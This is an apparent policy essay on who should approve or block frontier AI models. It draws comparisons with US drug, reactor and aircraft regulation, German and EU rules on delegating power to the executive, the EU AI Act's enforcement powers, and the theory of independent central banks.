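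Secret requests also tend to stay out of court, because a company that agrees to a request has no order for a judge to review. The company could claim that officials coerced it, but it would be suing the people whose goodwill it needs for its next release. It would probably be seeking only a few weeks of lost sales, and the delay would be over before the first hearing. OpenAI, for example, had what it wanted by July 8.

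Customers would face a different problem, which is proving that the government caused their loss. If a startup lost two weeks of access to GPT-5.6 and sued, the government would say that OpenAI made its own decision. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that people who said officials had pressured social media companies into removing their posts could not sue, because they had not traced the removals closely enough to the pressure. OpenAI's public statement that it acted at the government's request would help the startup considerably, but the next lab may not disclose such a request.

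## Who decides on drugs, reactors and aircraft?

Congress set up approval systems for dangerous products long before the secret AI framework of 2026. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026) opposes an AI version of the FDA, the drug regulator, but thinks it would be better than the White House's current approach. He argues that an approval system created by Congress has to tie its decisions to specific risks, publish its reasons and hear appeals, and that the statute details what officials may do. The claim about statutory detail is fairly accurate for drugs but much less so for nuclear reactors.

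| | Drugs | Reactors | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Congress decided | No sale of a new drug without approval | No civilian reactor without a license | No new airliner in service without certificates |
| Standard in the statute | Safe, with "substantial evidence" that it works | "Adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" | "Minimum standards required in the interest of safety" |
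| What the agency decides | Whether a drug's benefits justify its risks | How much protection is adequate, and whether a plant provides it | The detailed design rules, and whether a design meets them |
| What Congress kept or took back | Trials of heritable embryo editing | The waste site and some agreements with other countries | The terms on which manufacturers' employees do certification work |

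### Drugs: Congress chose the kind of proof

In 1938 Congress required companies to test new drugs for safety before selling them, and in 1962 it required them to prove that the drugs work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Drug Approval Process*. The 1962 law followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer had kept thalidomide off the American market under the existing safety rule, so the law that followed the scandal dealt with effectiveness instead.

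Congress banned unapproved drugs in section 505 of the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938). The U.S. Code's *New drugs* requires an applicant to submit "full reports of investigations" into the drug's safety. The 1962 law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, a term whose full definition appears in the Fourth Circuit's *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972). The evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, and it must allow such experts to conclude, "fairly and responsibly", that the drug will have the effect claimed on its label when used as directed. The company writes that claim and the FDA checks it.

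The FDA later defined "adequate and well-controlled" in a rule. *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a trial to separate the drug's effect from other influences, such as the placebo effect or a change in the disease itself. Though the statute gave little detail, it gave the FDA grounds to act against products already on sale. One company sold drugs containing citrus bioflavonoid, a plant compound, and submitted no studies of the required kind. The FDA withdrew approval of the drugs, and the Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1973.

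Congress did not specify how much risk a drug may carry, so FDA officials make a value judgment about every drug. For example, they approve chemotherapy, which damages healthy cells, because untreated cancer is worse. Each judgment covers only one product and one stated use.

The FDA normally has to offer a company a hearing before it withdraws an approval, but section 505 also lets the health secretary suspend an approval immediately if he finds "an imminent hazard to the public health". The act forbids him to delegate this power, so a cabinet member has to take responsibility for using it. He must notify the company promptly and offer it an expedited hearing. Export law gave Anthropic no comparable right to a hearing after the Commerce Department's letter in June.

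### Reactors: "adequate protection"

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. Before a plant may operate, the act requires regulators to find that it will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" (quoted in D.C. Circuit, 1975). The act does not define "adequate" or set a limit on risk. Many of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own rules require "reasonable assurance" of safety, which is little more precise.

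Congress left the standard vague on purpose. In his message proposing the law, President Eisenhower called it "unwise to try to anticipate by law all of the many problems" of an industry that did not yet exist. Supporters of a broad AI statute could make the same argument.

The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968) shows how much freedom the Atomic Energy Act gave the regulator. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, objected to two reactors planned about 25 miles south of the city. He wanted the commission to consider whether they could survive an attack from Cuba. The commission refused, and the court upheld its decision. The judges called the act "virtually unique" in how much responsibility it gave an agency "free of close prescription". They thought Congress had been worried about accidents and stolen nuclear material, and that requiring protection against foreign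 weapons would have stifled civilian nuclear power.

Siegel argued that the commission had misread its statute, not that Congress had delegated too much, so the case did not test the act's constitutionality. But the judges showed no unease about the act's breadth, and a 2013 appeals court decision listed on the case-law site Syfert repeats their description. The "adequate protection" standard would probably survive the Supreme Court's current test because it closely resembles the clean-air standard that the Court upheld in *Whitman*.

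Regulators have also used this freedom on questions much larger than a single plant. In the 1970s the commission considered letting companies recover plutonium from used reactor fuel on a large scale. President Carter opposed the practice because plutonium can be used in bombs, and the commission ended its proceedings. This stopped the development of a branch of the industry without a vote in Congress. An appeals court held that the commission had acted within its authority, in a ruling reproduced in Open Casebook's *Nuclear Regulation*.

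Congress has occasionally stepped in. The original Atomic Energy Commission both regulated nuclear power and promoted it. The historians Mazuzan and Walker describe its constant effort to protect the public without imposing rules that would hold back the industry. In 1974 Congress separated the two jobs and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 2005, after the September 11 attacks, Congress told the commission to revise its rule on the attacks a plant must be able to resist and listed factors to consider, but left the commission to decide how much protection was enough.

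### Aircraft: when the manufacturer does the checking

The maker of a new airliner needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which confirms that the design meets the agency's safety rules. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) describes the process, in which the FAA reviews engineering data and carries out inspections and tests. The maker then needs a production certificate for its manufacturing, and each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate. If a design has unusual features that the rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. A company that modifies an approved design can apply for an amended certificate, which usually involves a narrower review.

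The FAA relies on manufacturers' employees for much of this work, a practice that dates to the 1920s. In 2021 its certification service had about 1,350 staff to oversee about 1,600 manufacturers, and the office that dealt mainly with Boeing had about 40. Under a program created in 2005, a company can run a unit whose members approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf. In that role they are legally independent of their employer. The FAA argues that this lets its own experts concentrate on new and safety-critical features. Congress generally encouraged the practice, and in 2018 it required the FAA by law to make full use of it.

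Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft first approved in 1967. Its larger engines affected how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The software took readings from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which air meets the aircraft. Boeing changed the design of MCAS in March 2016, and that September the FAA delegated to Boeing the certification of the computer that ran it. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

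After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX would cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times its limit of one death per 10 million. It expected about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet if the software wasn't fixed. The FAA decided that new pilot instructions would reduce the risk enough until July 2019, but a second MAX crashed that March. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA did not see full details of how MCAS worked until January 2019, almost two years after it approved the aircraft.

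The inquiries agreed that the process had failed but disagreed on how much delegation was to blame. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, found "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Some of Boeing's authorized representatives had raised concerns within the company without telling the FAA, Business Jet Traveler reports. In a 2016 survey of the Boeing unit, almost 40 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

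A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary still called delegation appropriate and effective, provided the units were fully independent. It also thought that treating the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in it had led the FAA to misunderstand MCAS. Because the FAA did not understand what MCAS could do, it could not decide sensibly whether to delegate the system's review. This finding is the most useful for AI, because a regulator that depended on labs to explain their own models could easily make the same mistake.

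Congress reformed the program in December 2020 instead of abolishing it. The law requires the FAA to approve the members of each company's unit, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*. Elias explains that it also outlaws interference with their work and lets the FAA fine a manufacturer up to $1 million per violation for withholding safety-critical information about a design. The FAA may no longer pay its employees bonuses for meeting certification deadlines. The law also repealed the parts of the 2018 act that had pushed the agency to speed up certification and delegate more.

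One provision went further and set a deadline after which new airliners would need a modern cockpit alert system. Two versions of the MAX missed it, and in December 2022 Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements. Because the design requirement was written into law, Congress had to vote on exceptions for one company's product. A statute that prescribed a particular safeguard for AI models could lead to similar lobbying for exemptions.

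### Decisions that Congress kept

Congress has sometimes kept the decision for itself. Since December 2015, a rider attached to its yearly spending laws has stopped the FDA from considering trials that involve editing a human embryo's genes in a way that later generations would inherit. Normally a company may begin testing a treatment on people 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency objects. Under the rider, the FDA may not acknowledge an application for an embryo-editing trial of this kind, and the application counts as never received, so the 30 days never begin.

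The rider is broad enough to also block a technique for preventing inherited disease by replacing faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Britain's Parliament voted to allow that technique in 2015. Because the FDA cannot review an application, American officials don't produce the evidence that might change legislators' minds. But the rider does make members return to the question. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the rider out of a draft bill, and the full committee put it back.

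Congress kept a direct role in deciding where to bury nuclear waste. A 1982 law let the president recommend a site and let the state concerned object. Congress could override the objection only by passing a joint resolution, which goes to the president like any other bill. President George W. Bush recommended Yucca Mountain in Nevada in February 2002, and Nevada's governor objected in April. The House voted 306 to 117 to override him, the Senate followed in July, and Bush signed the resolution. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still had to decide whether the repository was safe enough to license. The commission never reached a decision because the Obama administration abandoned the project and Congress stopped funding it. The 2002 vote gave the choice of site democratic authority but did not end Nevada's opposition.

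Congress also reviews the agreements that the United States must normally sign with a country before American companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel there. The Atomic Energy Act lists conditions meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. An agreement that meets them all takes effect after a waiting period unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it, which the president can veto. If the president wants to waive a condition, Congress must vote to approve the agreement. The agreement with India, which had tested nuclear weapons and did not allow inspections of all its nuclear sites, needed such a vote in 2008.

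In all these cases, technical evidence matters but cannot settle the question. A geologist can estimate how fast water moves through Yucca Mountain, but that estimate cannot determine whether Nevada should take waste from other states' reactors. The consequences are also hard to reverse, and many fall on people who have no say, such as future generations or foreigners threatened by a newly nuclear-armed state. Germany's constitutional court has likewise treated the basic decision on whether to use nuclear energy as parliament's to make.

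The three procedures differ in what happens if Congress does nothing. The embryo rider lapses if Congress fails to renew it, Nevada's objection would have stood, and an ordinary nuclear agreement goes ahead. Because Congress rarely agrees on anything, this default is at least as important as its right to vote. If an AI law allowed a lab to publish a model's weights unless Congress objected within 60 days, the lab could almost always publish. A law that required Congress to vote in favor first would amount to a ban in most years.

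### How much detail does Congress usually provide?

Congress routinely delegates power to agencies. In *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies*, McCann and Shipan (2022) used records of agency rulemaking and searches of statutory text to study major federal laws passed between 1947 and 2016, and found that more than 99 percent of them delegated power to agencies.

Bull (2025), in *The Once and Future Legislature*, measured how much guidance Congress gave agencies along with the power to make rules. He had two law students independently grade the detail of the statutory provisions behind every major rule that federal agencies issued in 2014 and 2018. "High" detail meant a measurable standard, such as a numerical limit on emissions. "Medium" meant a real restriction without a number, such as a requirement that a standard be technologically feasible. "Low" meant almost no restriction.

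| What the statute specifies | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 4.7% | 47.4% | 47.9% |
| Who or what it covers | 7.9% | 44.2% | 47.9% |
| How strict the rules may be | 7.4% | 28.8% | 63.7% |

Only about 5 percent of the statutes had an expiry date, while a third set a timetable for issuing rules.

Bull concludes that Congress can give better instructions but often chooses not to. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which published his study, campaigns for stricter limits on delegation, and his conclusion supports its position. The percentages also leave out the many provisions that gave agencies no substantive direction. Still, the figures reflect poorly on Congress and undermine the claim that it cannot write detailed laws. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *A database to track the administrative state like never before* is much larger, with over 56,000 delegations, and classes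 37 percent of them as general grants of power. The two results are not directly comparable because they count different things.

Other democracies may delegate even more. Legal Planet's *Does the US have a delegation problem* (2019) reports on a comparison in which Canada left considerably more to its agencies than the United States did, and Congress wrote unusually detailed laws.

Bull acknowledges that more detail is not always better. Congress once specified the order of the liners and drainage layers in landfills. The design proved impractical, and the Environmental Protection Agency had to add to it at extra cost. Bull prefers the law on energy-efficient appliances, which requires officials to seek the largest improvement that is "technologically feasible and economically justified" and lists the factors they must weigh. He would probably rate "adequate protection" as low detail, as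 he does "protecting public health".

### Is a frontier model like an aircraft?

Anthropic has proposed an approval system modeled on aviation, but a frontier model, unlike an airliner, has no known purpose. A drug has a known purpose too, and the FDA judges it against the claim on its label. A lab could make a similar claim about its model, for example that it gives beginners no extra help in making a pathogen. Evaluators can test that claim, but it covers one danger among many, and users keep finding new uses for a model after its release.

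A bigger problem is that evaluators need many trials to show that failures are rare. If they run *n* independent trials of a model and see no catastrophic failure, they can be 95 percent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because a model with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of a clean record, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in 10 million, they would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

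Aircraft engineers can avoid much testing by combining the known failure rates of separate parts. If each of two independent sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, lacked that protection because it relied on one sensor. Nobody can yet divide a language model into parts with known failure rates. Its failures are also not independent, because a user who finds a way around the safeguards can reuse and share it.

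The 737 MAX was also a software problem, which makes the contrast with AI less sharp. Boeing's safety case depended on wrong assumptions about how quickly pilots would recognize a malfunction and respond. Aviation's figures are most reliable for mechanical parts and least reliable where people interact with software, which is where most of the risk from AI lies.

Deliberate misuse weakens the comparison with reactors as well. In Siegel's case, the commission could leave enemy attack out of its review because the armed forces were responsible for preventing it. Malicious use is one of the main dangers of AI. If Congress copied the words "adequate protection" into an AI statute without mentioning misuse, a regulator might claim similar freedom to ignore it.

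Several features of the older systems would still work for AI. Congress can put the burden of proof on the lab and specify the kind of evidence required, as it did for drugs. It can create an emergency power to suspend a model and require a prompt hearing when that power is used. It can also protect testers from pressure by their employer, as it did after the 737 MAX crashes.

It would be harder to justify letting an agency decide how much risk from frontier AI is acceptable. Congress can let the FAA choose a limit on deaths per flight hour because passengers, airlines and manufacturers all want aircraft that don't crash, and a century of accidents has shown what is achievable. People disagree much more about how much risk of catastrophe is worth taking for faster progress in AI, as they do about embryo editing.

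## Where do Germany and the EU draw the line?

In Germany, parliament must decide the most important, or "essential", questions itself and cannot delegate them to a minister or regulator, even with good instructions. The Federal Constitutional Court developed this rule in the 1970s from the constitution's principles of democracy and the rule of law. It applies above all where the state regulates basic rights. In 1977, for example, the court held that legislators, not education ministries alone, must decide whether schools introduce sex education.

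The following year, the Federal Constitutional Court applied the rule to a dangerous technology in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978, BVerfGE 49, 89). The case is still the closest European precedent for deciding who should approve or reject frontier AI.

### The Kalkar reactor

In December 1972, officials issued a first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A fast breeder produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. The fuel it produces is mainly plutonium, which can also be used in bombs. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked.

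A local court rejected his claim, but the higher administrative court in Münster had doubts about the statute itself. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a license only if the operator took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The Münster judges thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for a technology with such large consequences, and they asked the Constitutional Court whether the clause was valid. *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978) records their view that the clause violated the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law insofar as it let officials license fast breeders.

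The Constitutional Court held that parliament need not make every important decision, even though voters directly elect only its members, because the constitution gives the government powers and democratic legitimacy of its own. But only the legislature could decide whether to allow nuclear energy at all. The court called this a "fundamental and essential decision" because it affected citizens' freedom, equality and general living conditions so deeply. It found that the legislature had made that decision by passing the Atomic Energy Act, which covered fast breeders too. Legislators did not have to state in the Act that they accepted the risks, since they bore political responsibility for them anyway.

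The court then approved the open-ended safety standard. It compared three ways of writing one. A statute can refer to "generally recognized technical rules", which only require officials to find out what most practitioners think, but those rules lag behind new technology. It can refer to the "state of the art", which is more current but harder for officials to establish. The Atomic Energy Act went further by referring to existing scientific knowledge. If a precaution is scientifically necessary but engineers cannot yet build it, officials must refuse the license. The judges called this a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights" and thought rigid rules, even if parliament could write them, would make reactors less safe.

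The court also addressed residual risk, the chance of an accident that remains despite all precautions. It read the act as allowing a license even when officials cannot rule out future damage with absolute certainty. The probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and the worse the potential harm, the lower it must be. The executive decides whether it is low enough, because it can adjust safety measures faster than parliament can. All citizens have to bear the uncertainty that remains beyond the limits of "practical reason".

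This is the weakest part of the ruling, because how much risk of a nuclear accident to tolerate is largely a value judgment. The court's defense is that parliament had at least set the goal of the best possible protection and left officials to work out what that meant for each plant. That defense works when engineers broadly agree on what the best protection is, but it would work less well for frontier AI, where nobody knows how low the risk can go.

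Finally, the court said that if new developments undermine the basis of the original decision, the constitution may oblige the legislature to reconsider it. That duty had not yet arisen, because Kalkar was a prototype meant to inform a decision about commercial breeders in the 1990s at the earliest. Until then the political branches had to judge the danger, and judges had no legal criteria for second-guessing them. The duty is therefore hard to enforce, but the US nondelegation doctrine has no equivalent.

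The Bundestag, the elected chamber, returned to the subject within months. The agenda in its *125. Sitzung* (1978) lists motions on the Kalkar reactor and on a commission of inquiry for December 14, 1978. Builders finished the reactor in 1985, but it never ran. Besides parliament's approval, it needed an operating license. According to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, the operators could not get one because the state's governing party had turned against nuclear energy, and the project ended in March 1991.

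In 2010 Germany's legislature extended reactors' operating lives by an average of 12 years. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, it reversed the extension and sped up the country's exit from nuclear energy. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Urteil BVG zum Verfassungsbeschwerdeverfahren* (2016) accepts that legislators could treat Fukushima as a reason to act even without new findings about danger. But it also finds that the 2011 law violated property rights in part, because it made no provision for companies that could not use up their original electricity allowances, or for investments they had made in reliance on the 2010 extension. A legislature can therefore withdraw its approval of a technology based on a value judgment, though it may have to pay compensation.

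### The same idea in EU law

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, pass most EU laws together. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets them authorize the Commission, the EU's executive, to supplement or amend the "non-essential elements" of a law through delegated acts. The essential elements must stay in the law itself. The law must also define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation, and it may let either Parliament or the Council revoke the power or veto a delegated act.

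The leading test comes from the European Court of Justice's *European Parliament v Council of the European Union* (2012). The case arose under an older procedure, but Article 290 now contains the same principle. The EU's border code allowed "additional measures" on surveillance, provided they touched only non-essential elements. In 2010 the Council used that clause to adopt rules for sea patrols that let guards stop, search and seize ships, detain the people on board and hand them over to another country. Parliament did not use its chance to veto the rules, but it then sued. The Court let the case go ahead because a chance to veto a measure cannot replace judicial review.

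The Court held that the legislature may not delegate provisions that require "political choices" within its own responsibilities. Judges identify these provisions from objective factors, and the legislature's own label does not bind them. The patrol rules failed because deciding what guards could do meant weighing conflicting interests, including the sovereignty of the countries whose flags the ships flew, and because the powers interfered so seriously with the rights of the people on board that the legislature had to be involved. The Council had called some of the rules non-binding guidelines, but this did not change the result because the rules became part of operational plans that guards had to follow.

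The Court annulled the rules but kept them in effect until new ones could replace them. The Commission then made a fresh proposal, according to *Where human rights meet administrative law*.

Stricter limits apply when the EU gives power to a body outside the Commission. In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), an Italian steel company challenged a scrap metal levy administered by two bodies under Belgian private law. The Court ruled that an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers, subject to strict review, but not wide discretion to make economic policy.

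Britain relied on *Meroni* when it challenged the powers of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). A 2012 law let the agency ban short selling, a way of betting that a share's price will fall. The Court upheld the power in 2014 because the law limited it closely. ESMA could act only if a threat to financial markets or financial stability had cross-border effects and national authorities had failed to deal with it adequately. Any ban lapsed after three months unless ESMA renewed it.

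*Meroni* does not restrict the EU's present AI regulator, the AI Office, because the AI Act defines the office as a function of the Commission, as the annotated text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75* shows. The limits would matter if the EU set up a separate AI agency. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate models, but this raises less difficulty because the experts report findings and the Commission decides.

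### Who decides what under the AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose models and adds duties for those with "systemic risk", roughly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It applies to any lab that places a model on the EU market, wherever the lab is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

| Decision | Who makes it | Main check |
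|---|---|---|
| What systemic risk means and what labs must do about it | Parliament and Council, in the act | Only a new law can change it |
| The training-compute threshold, now 10²⁵ operations | Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or Council can object within three months, or revoke the power |
| Whether a model below the threshold also counts | Commission, using criteria in an annex | The lab can ask for a reassessment or sue |
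| Procedures for evaluations and fines | Commission, by implementing act | A committee of national representatives |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Commission | EU courts |

The legislature itself imposed the main duties. Labs must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the risks include loss of human control and harmful manipulation. But the act does not specify how much risk may remain. Under the voluntary code of practice of 2025, each lab sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. The EU has thus delegated the decision that the Kalkar court left with the executive, much of it to the companies.

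Moving the compute threshold is probably a non-essential change. The act defines the category by capability, and the threshold only creates a presumption. A lab above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it. If the figure rose to 10²⁶, the Commission would have to make the case for designating models between the old and new thresholds, where labs now have to argue against it. Raising it so far that no existing model qualified would be an essential change, because the Commission would in effect have repealed the legislature's rules. California's lawmakers were more cautious and kept every change to their threshold for themselves.

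Article 93 of the act lets the Commission request that a lab restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can fine a lab that refuses. The standard is loose, but the legislature expressly granted the power. The US Commerce Department had to look for a similar power in a 2018 export statute when it acted against Anthropic.

The Commission could not enforce these provisions against labs until August 2, 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and require their withdrawal (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24.

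The EU's capacity to enforce the AI Act is more doubtful than its authority to do so. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, 高 reports.

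The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law from the same summer, postponed rules for certain high-risk uses of AI but confirmed that the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. It gave the Commission three new powers to make delegated acts, none of which concerns the compute threshold, and removed its power to approve codes of practice by implementing act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the Commission proposed the law on November 19, 2025, and it entered into force on July 27, 2026. This suggests that a legislature can revise an AI statute in about eight months.

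### A blocking power that the Commission wrote itself

On July 20, 2026, the European Commission adopted its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. They took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Much of the text is routine, such as the Commission's power to ask for access to a model's weights and a lab's right to at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. But Article 5(3) lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. It can do this only if the matter is urgent, with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects, and there is a "prima facie finding" that the lab has broken the act.

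A lab could use the 2012 ruling to challenge this power. Blocking a model interferes heavily with a business and requires weighing that harm against public safety, so arguably only the legislature could create the power. The European Commission cites as its authority two clauses of the AI Act, which let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. An order issued before any proceedings does not fit easily under either clause. The lab could also point to the amending law, dated twelve days earlier, in which the legislature itself laid down "certain essential elements" of the AI Office's powers over AI systems, the products that companies build on models.

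The Commission would reply that Article 93 already lets it have a model withdrawn, so the legislature made the political choice in 2024 and the new rules only let the Commission act quickly. This argument has some merit, because the border code in the 2012 case had no rules on what guards could do to ships or people they intercepted. But Article 93 provides for a request to the lab, whereas Article 5(3) provides for an order based on a first look at the evidence, with no expiry date. The lab has the slightly better case. Parliament and the Council could remove the doubt by writing the power into the act, with limits like those on ESMA.

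### Importance or guidance?

Under the US nondelegation doctrine, courts ask how much guidance Congress gave when it delegated a power. German and EU courts consider guidance too (Article 290, for example, requires defined objectives and scope), but they also ask whether a choice is so important that the legislature must make it. The legislature cannot delegate such a choice, however much guidance it gives.

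Suppose a statute let a minister decide whether companies may deploy AI that could replace most office workers, and listed ten factors for the minister to weigh. An American court would probably find the factors sufficient under the current test. The major questions doctrine would not help a challenger, because under it a decision's importance matters only when Congress has spoken unclearly. A German court could well strike the statute down on the reasoning in *Kalkar*, because parliament had not itself made a decision that would transform people's living conditions.

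In practice, German and American law can end up close together. Once the German court found that parliament had decided in favor of nuclear energy, it accepted a safety standard not much stricter than the "adequate protection" required by American nuclear law. The essential-matters rule ensures that parliament votes on whether to allow a technology, but it guarantees much less about how safe the technology must be.

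Critics object that "essential" is as hard to define as "major". German lawyers joke that a matter is essential if the Constitutional Court thinks it is. The EU test is partly circular because it reserves to the legislature political choices that fall within the legislature's responsibilities. Three weeks after the 2012 ruling, the Council's lawyers sent national ambassadors a note on essential and non-essential elements, *Judgment of the Court of Justice of 5 September 2012* (Council of the European Union, 2012).

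The best reply is that European judges have long experience of assessing how deeply a measure intrudes on basic rights, which is a more definite test than economic or political significance. A power to seize ships, for example, is a clear case of deep intrusion. A mistake may also do less harm, because the EU court can leave a measure in force while the legislature replaces it. This reply is only partly convincing for AI. An order to withdraw a model plainly affects the lab's rights, but the risk from releasing one is spread thinly over millions of people, unlike the risk from a reactor, which falls most heavily on those who live nearby.

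## Does the case for independent central banks apply to AI?

Interest rates are the best-known exception to the idea that elected representatives should settle the most important questions. A central bank such as the US Federal Reserve sets a short-term interest rate that affects mortgages, jobs and prices, and voters cannot remove the people who set it. The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve 14-year terms, and Congress does not control the bank's budget. A similar board could in principle decide when frontier models are safe to release.

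Legislatures gave up control of money largely because they did not trust themselves with it. By 1780 the Continental Congress had printed so much money to pay for the Revolutionary War that the currency was almost worthless. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts writes that Congress realized it would have to "tie its own hands". Congress created the Bank of North America, whose directors answered only to private shareholders. A decade later Alexander Hamilton wanted the First Bank of the United States to be able to resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies".

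### Why a promise of low inflation fails

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon in 1983, explained this temptation with a model. Workers and firms agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If inflation turns out higher, labor becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people, and output rises above its normal level. The government wants output to be above normal, perhaps because taxes discourage work. Society's loss is

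L = ½π² + (w/2)(b(π − πᵉ) − k)²

where π is inflation, πᵉ is expected inflation, w is the weight society puts on output, b is the effect of surprise inflation on output, and k is how far above normal the government wants output to be.

A government that chooses inflation anew each year takes expectations as given. It minimizes the loss by choosing π so that π + wb(b(π − πᵉ) − k) = 0. But people understand what the government wants and expect the inflation it will choose, so πᵉ = π and the equation reduces to π = wbk. Without a surprise, output stays at its normal level, so society gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

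Suppose w is 0.5, b is 1 and k is 4. Inflation is then 2 percent, and the total loss is 6, with 2 from inflation and 4 from the missing output. A binding promise of zero inflation would leave output the same and reduce the loss to 4.

An ordinary promise doesn't work because, if people believed it, the government could cut the loss to about 2.7 by creating inflation of about 1.3 percent. People would anticipate this and expect more inflation, which would raise the government's best choice again, until expected and actual inflation both settled at 2 percent. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes.

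Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 remedy was to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. If the banker puts a weight of only 0.1 on output, inflation falls to 0.4 percent, and society's loss, measured by its own weights, is 4.08. The drawback is that when something like an oil shock raises prices and cuts output, this banker will accept a deeper recession than society would choose. The legislature must also be unable to overrule the banker easily, because it will be tempted to demand lower interest rates once people have signed contracts that assume low inflation.

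The evidence broadly fits the theory. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared indices of central bank independence in 16 rich countries with average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Countries with more independent banks had lower inflation, without slower growth or higher unemployment. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, averaged about 3 percent inflation, while Spain and New Zealand averaged more than 7 percent.

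A correlation across 16 countries cannot show that independence caused the low inflation. Adam Posen argued that a strong financial industry, which dislikes inflation, wins political support for both low inflation and central bank independence. In *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, questions whether this explains why a Labour government made the Bank independent in 1997. He argues that a left-wing party has more to gain from independence, because investors fear it will allow inflation and charge it more to borrow. Investors' inflation expectations, measured from bond prices, fell within days of Labour's surprise announcement. This is better evidence of causation than the comparison of countries, though it comes from one event.

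Summers himself later had doubts about independence, telling Tucker in 2017 that the argument for it loses its force when inflation is too low rather than too high. Tucker replies that elected politicians would have struggled to cut rates as far as central banks did after 2008, because savers, many of whom vote, hated low rates.

### Which tasks suit unelected officials?

Governments have trouble keeping promises in many areas, so that trouble alone does not justify independence. The economists Alesina and Tabellini point out in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* that tax policy is full of time inconsistency, yet societies are reluctant to hand it to independent officials. Expertise is not a sufficient reason either because, as Tucker argues, an expert body can give public advice and leave the decision to a politician.

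He therefore sets seven conditions that a task must meet before a legislature insulates an agency from both elected branches. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints them from his book. Ordinary interest-rate policy meets them fairly well.

| Tucker's condition | Interest rates |
|---|---|
| The legislature can specify the goal | Stable prices, which statisticians measure every month |
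| Public preferences are stable and concern a major social cost | Few people want high inflation |
| Government has trouble committing to a settled policy | The inflation bias |
| Experts expect the tools to work, and some of those experts are outside the agency | Economists everywhere study the effects of rate changes |
| The agency makes no big choices about distribution, values or political power | Higher rates help savers and hurt borrowers, but later cuts can reverse this |
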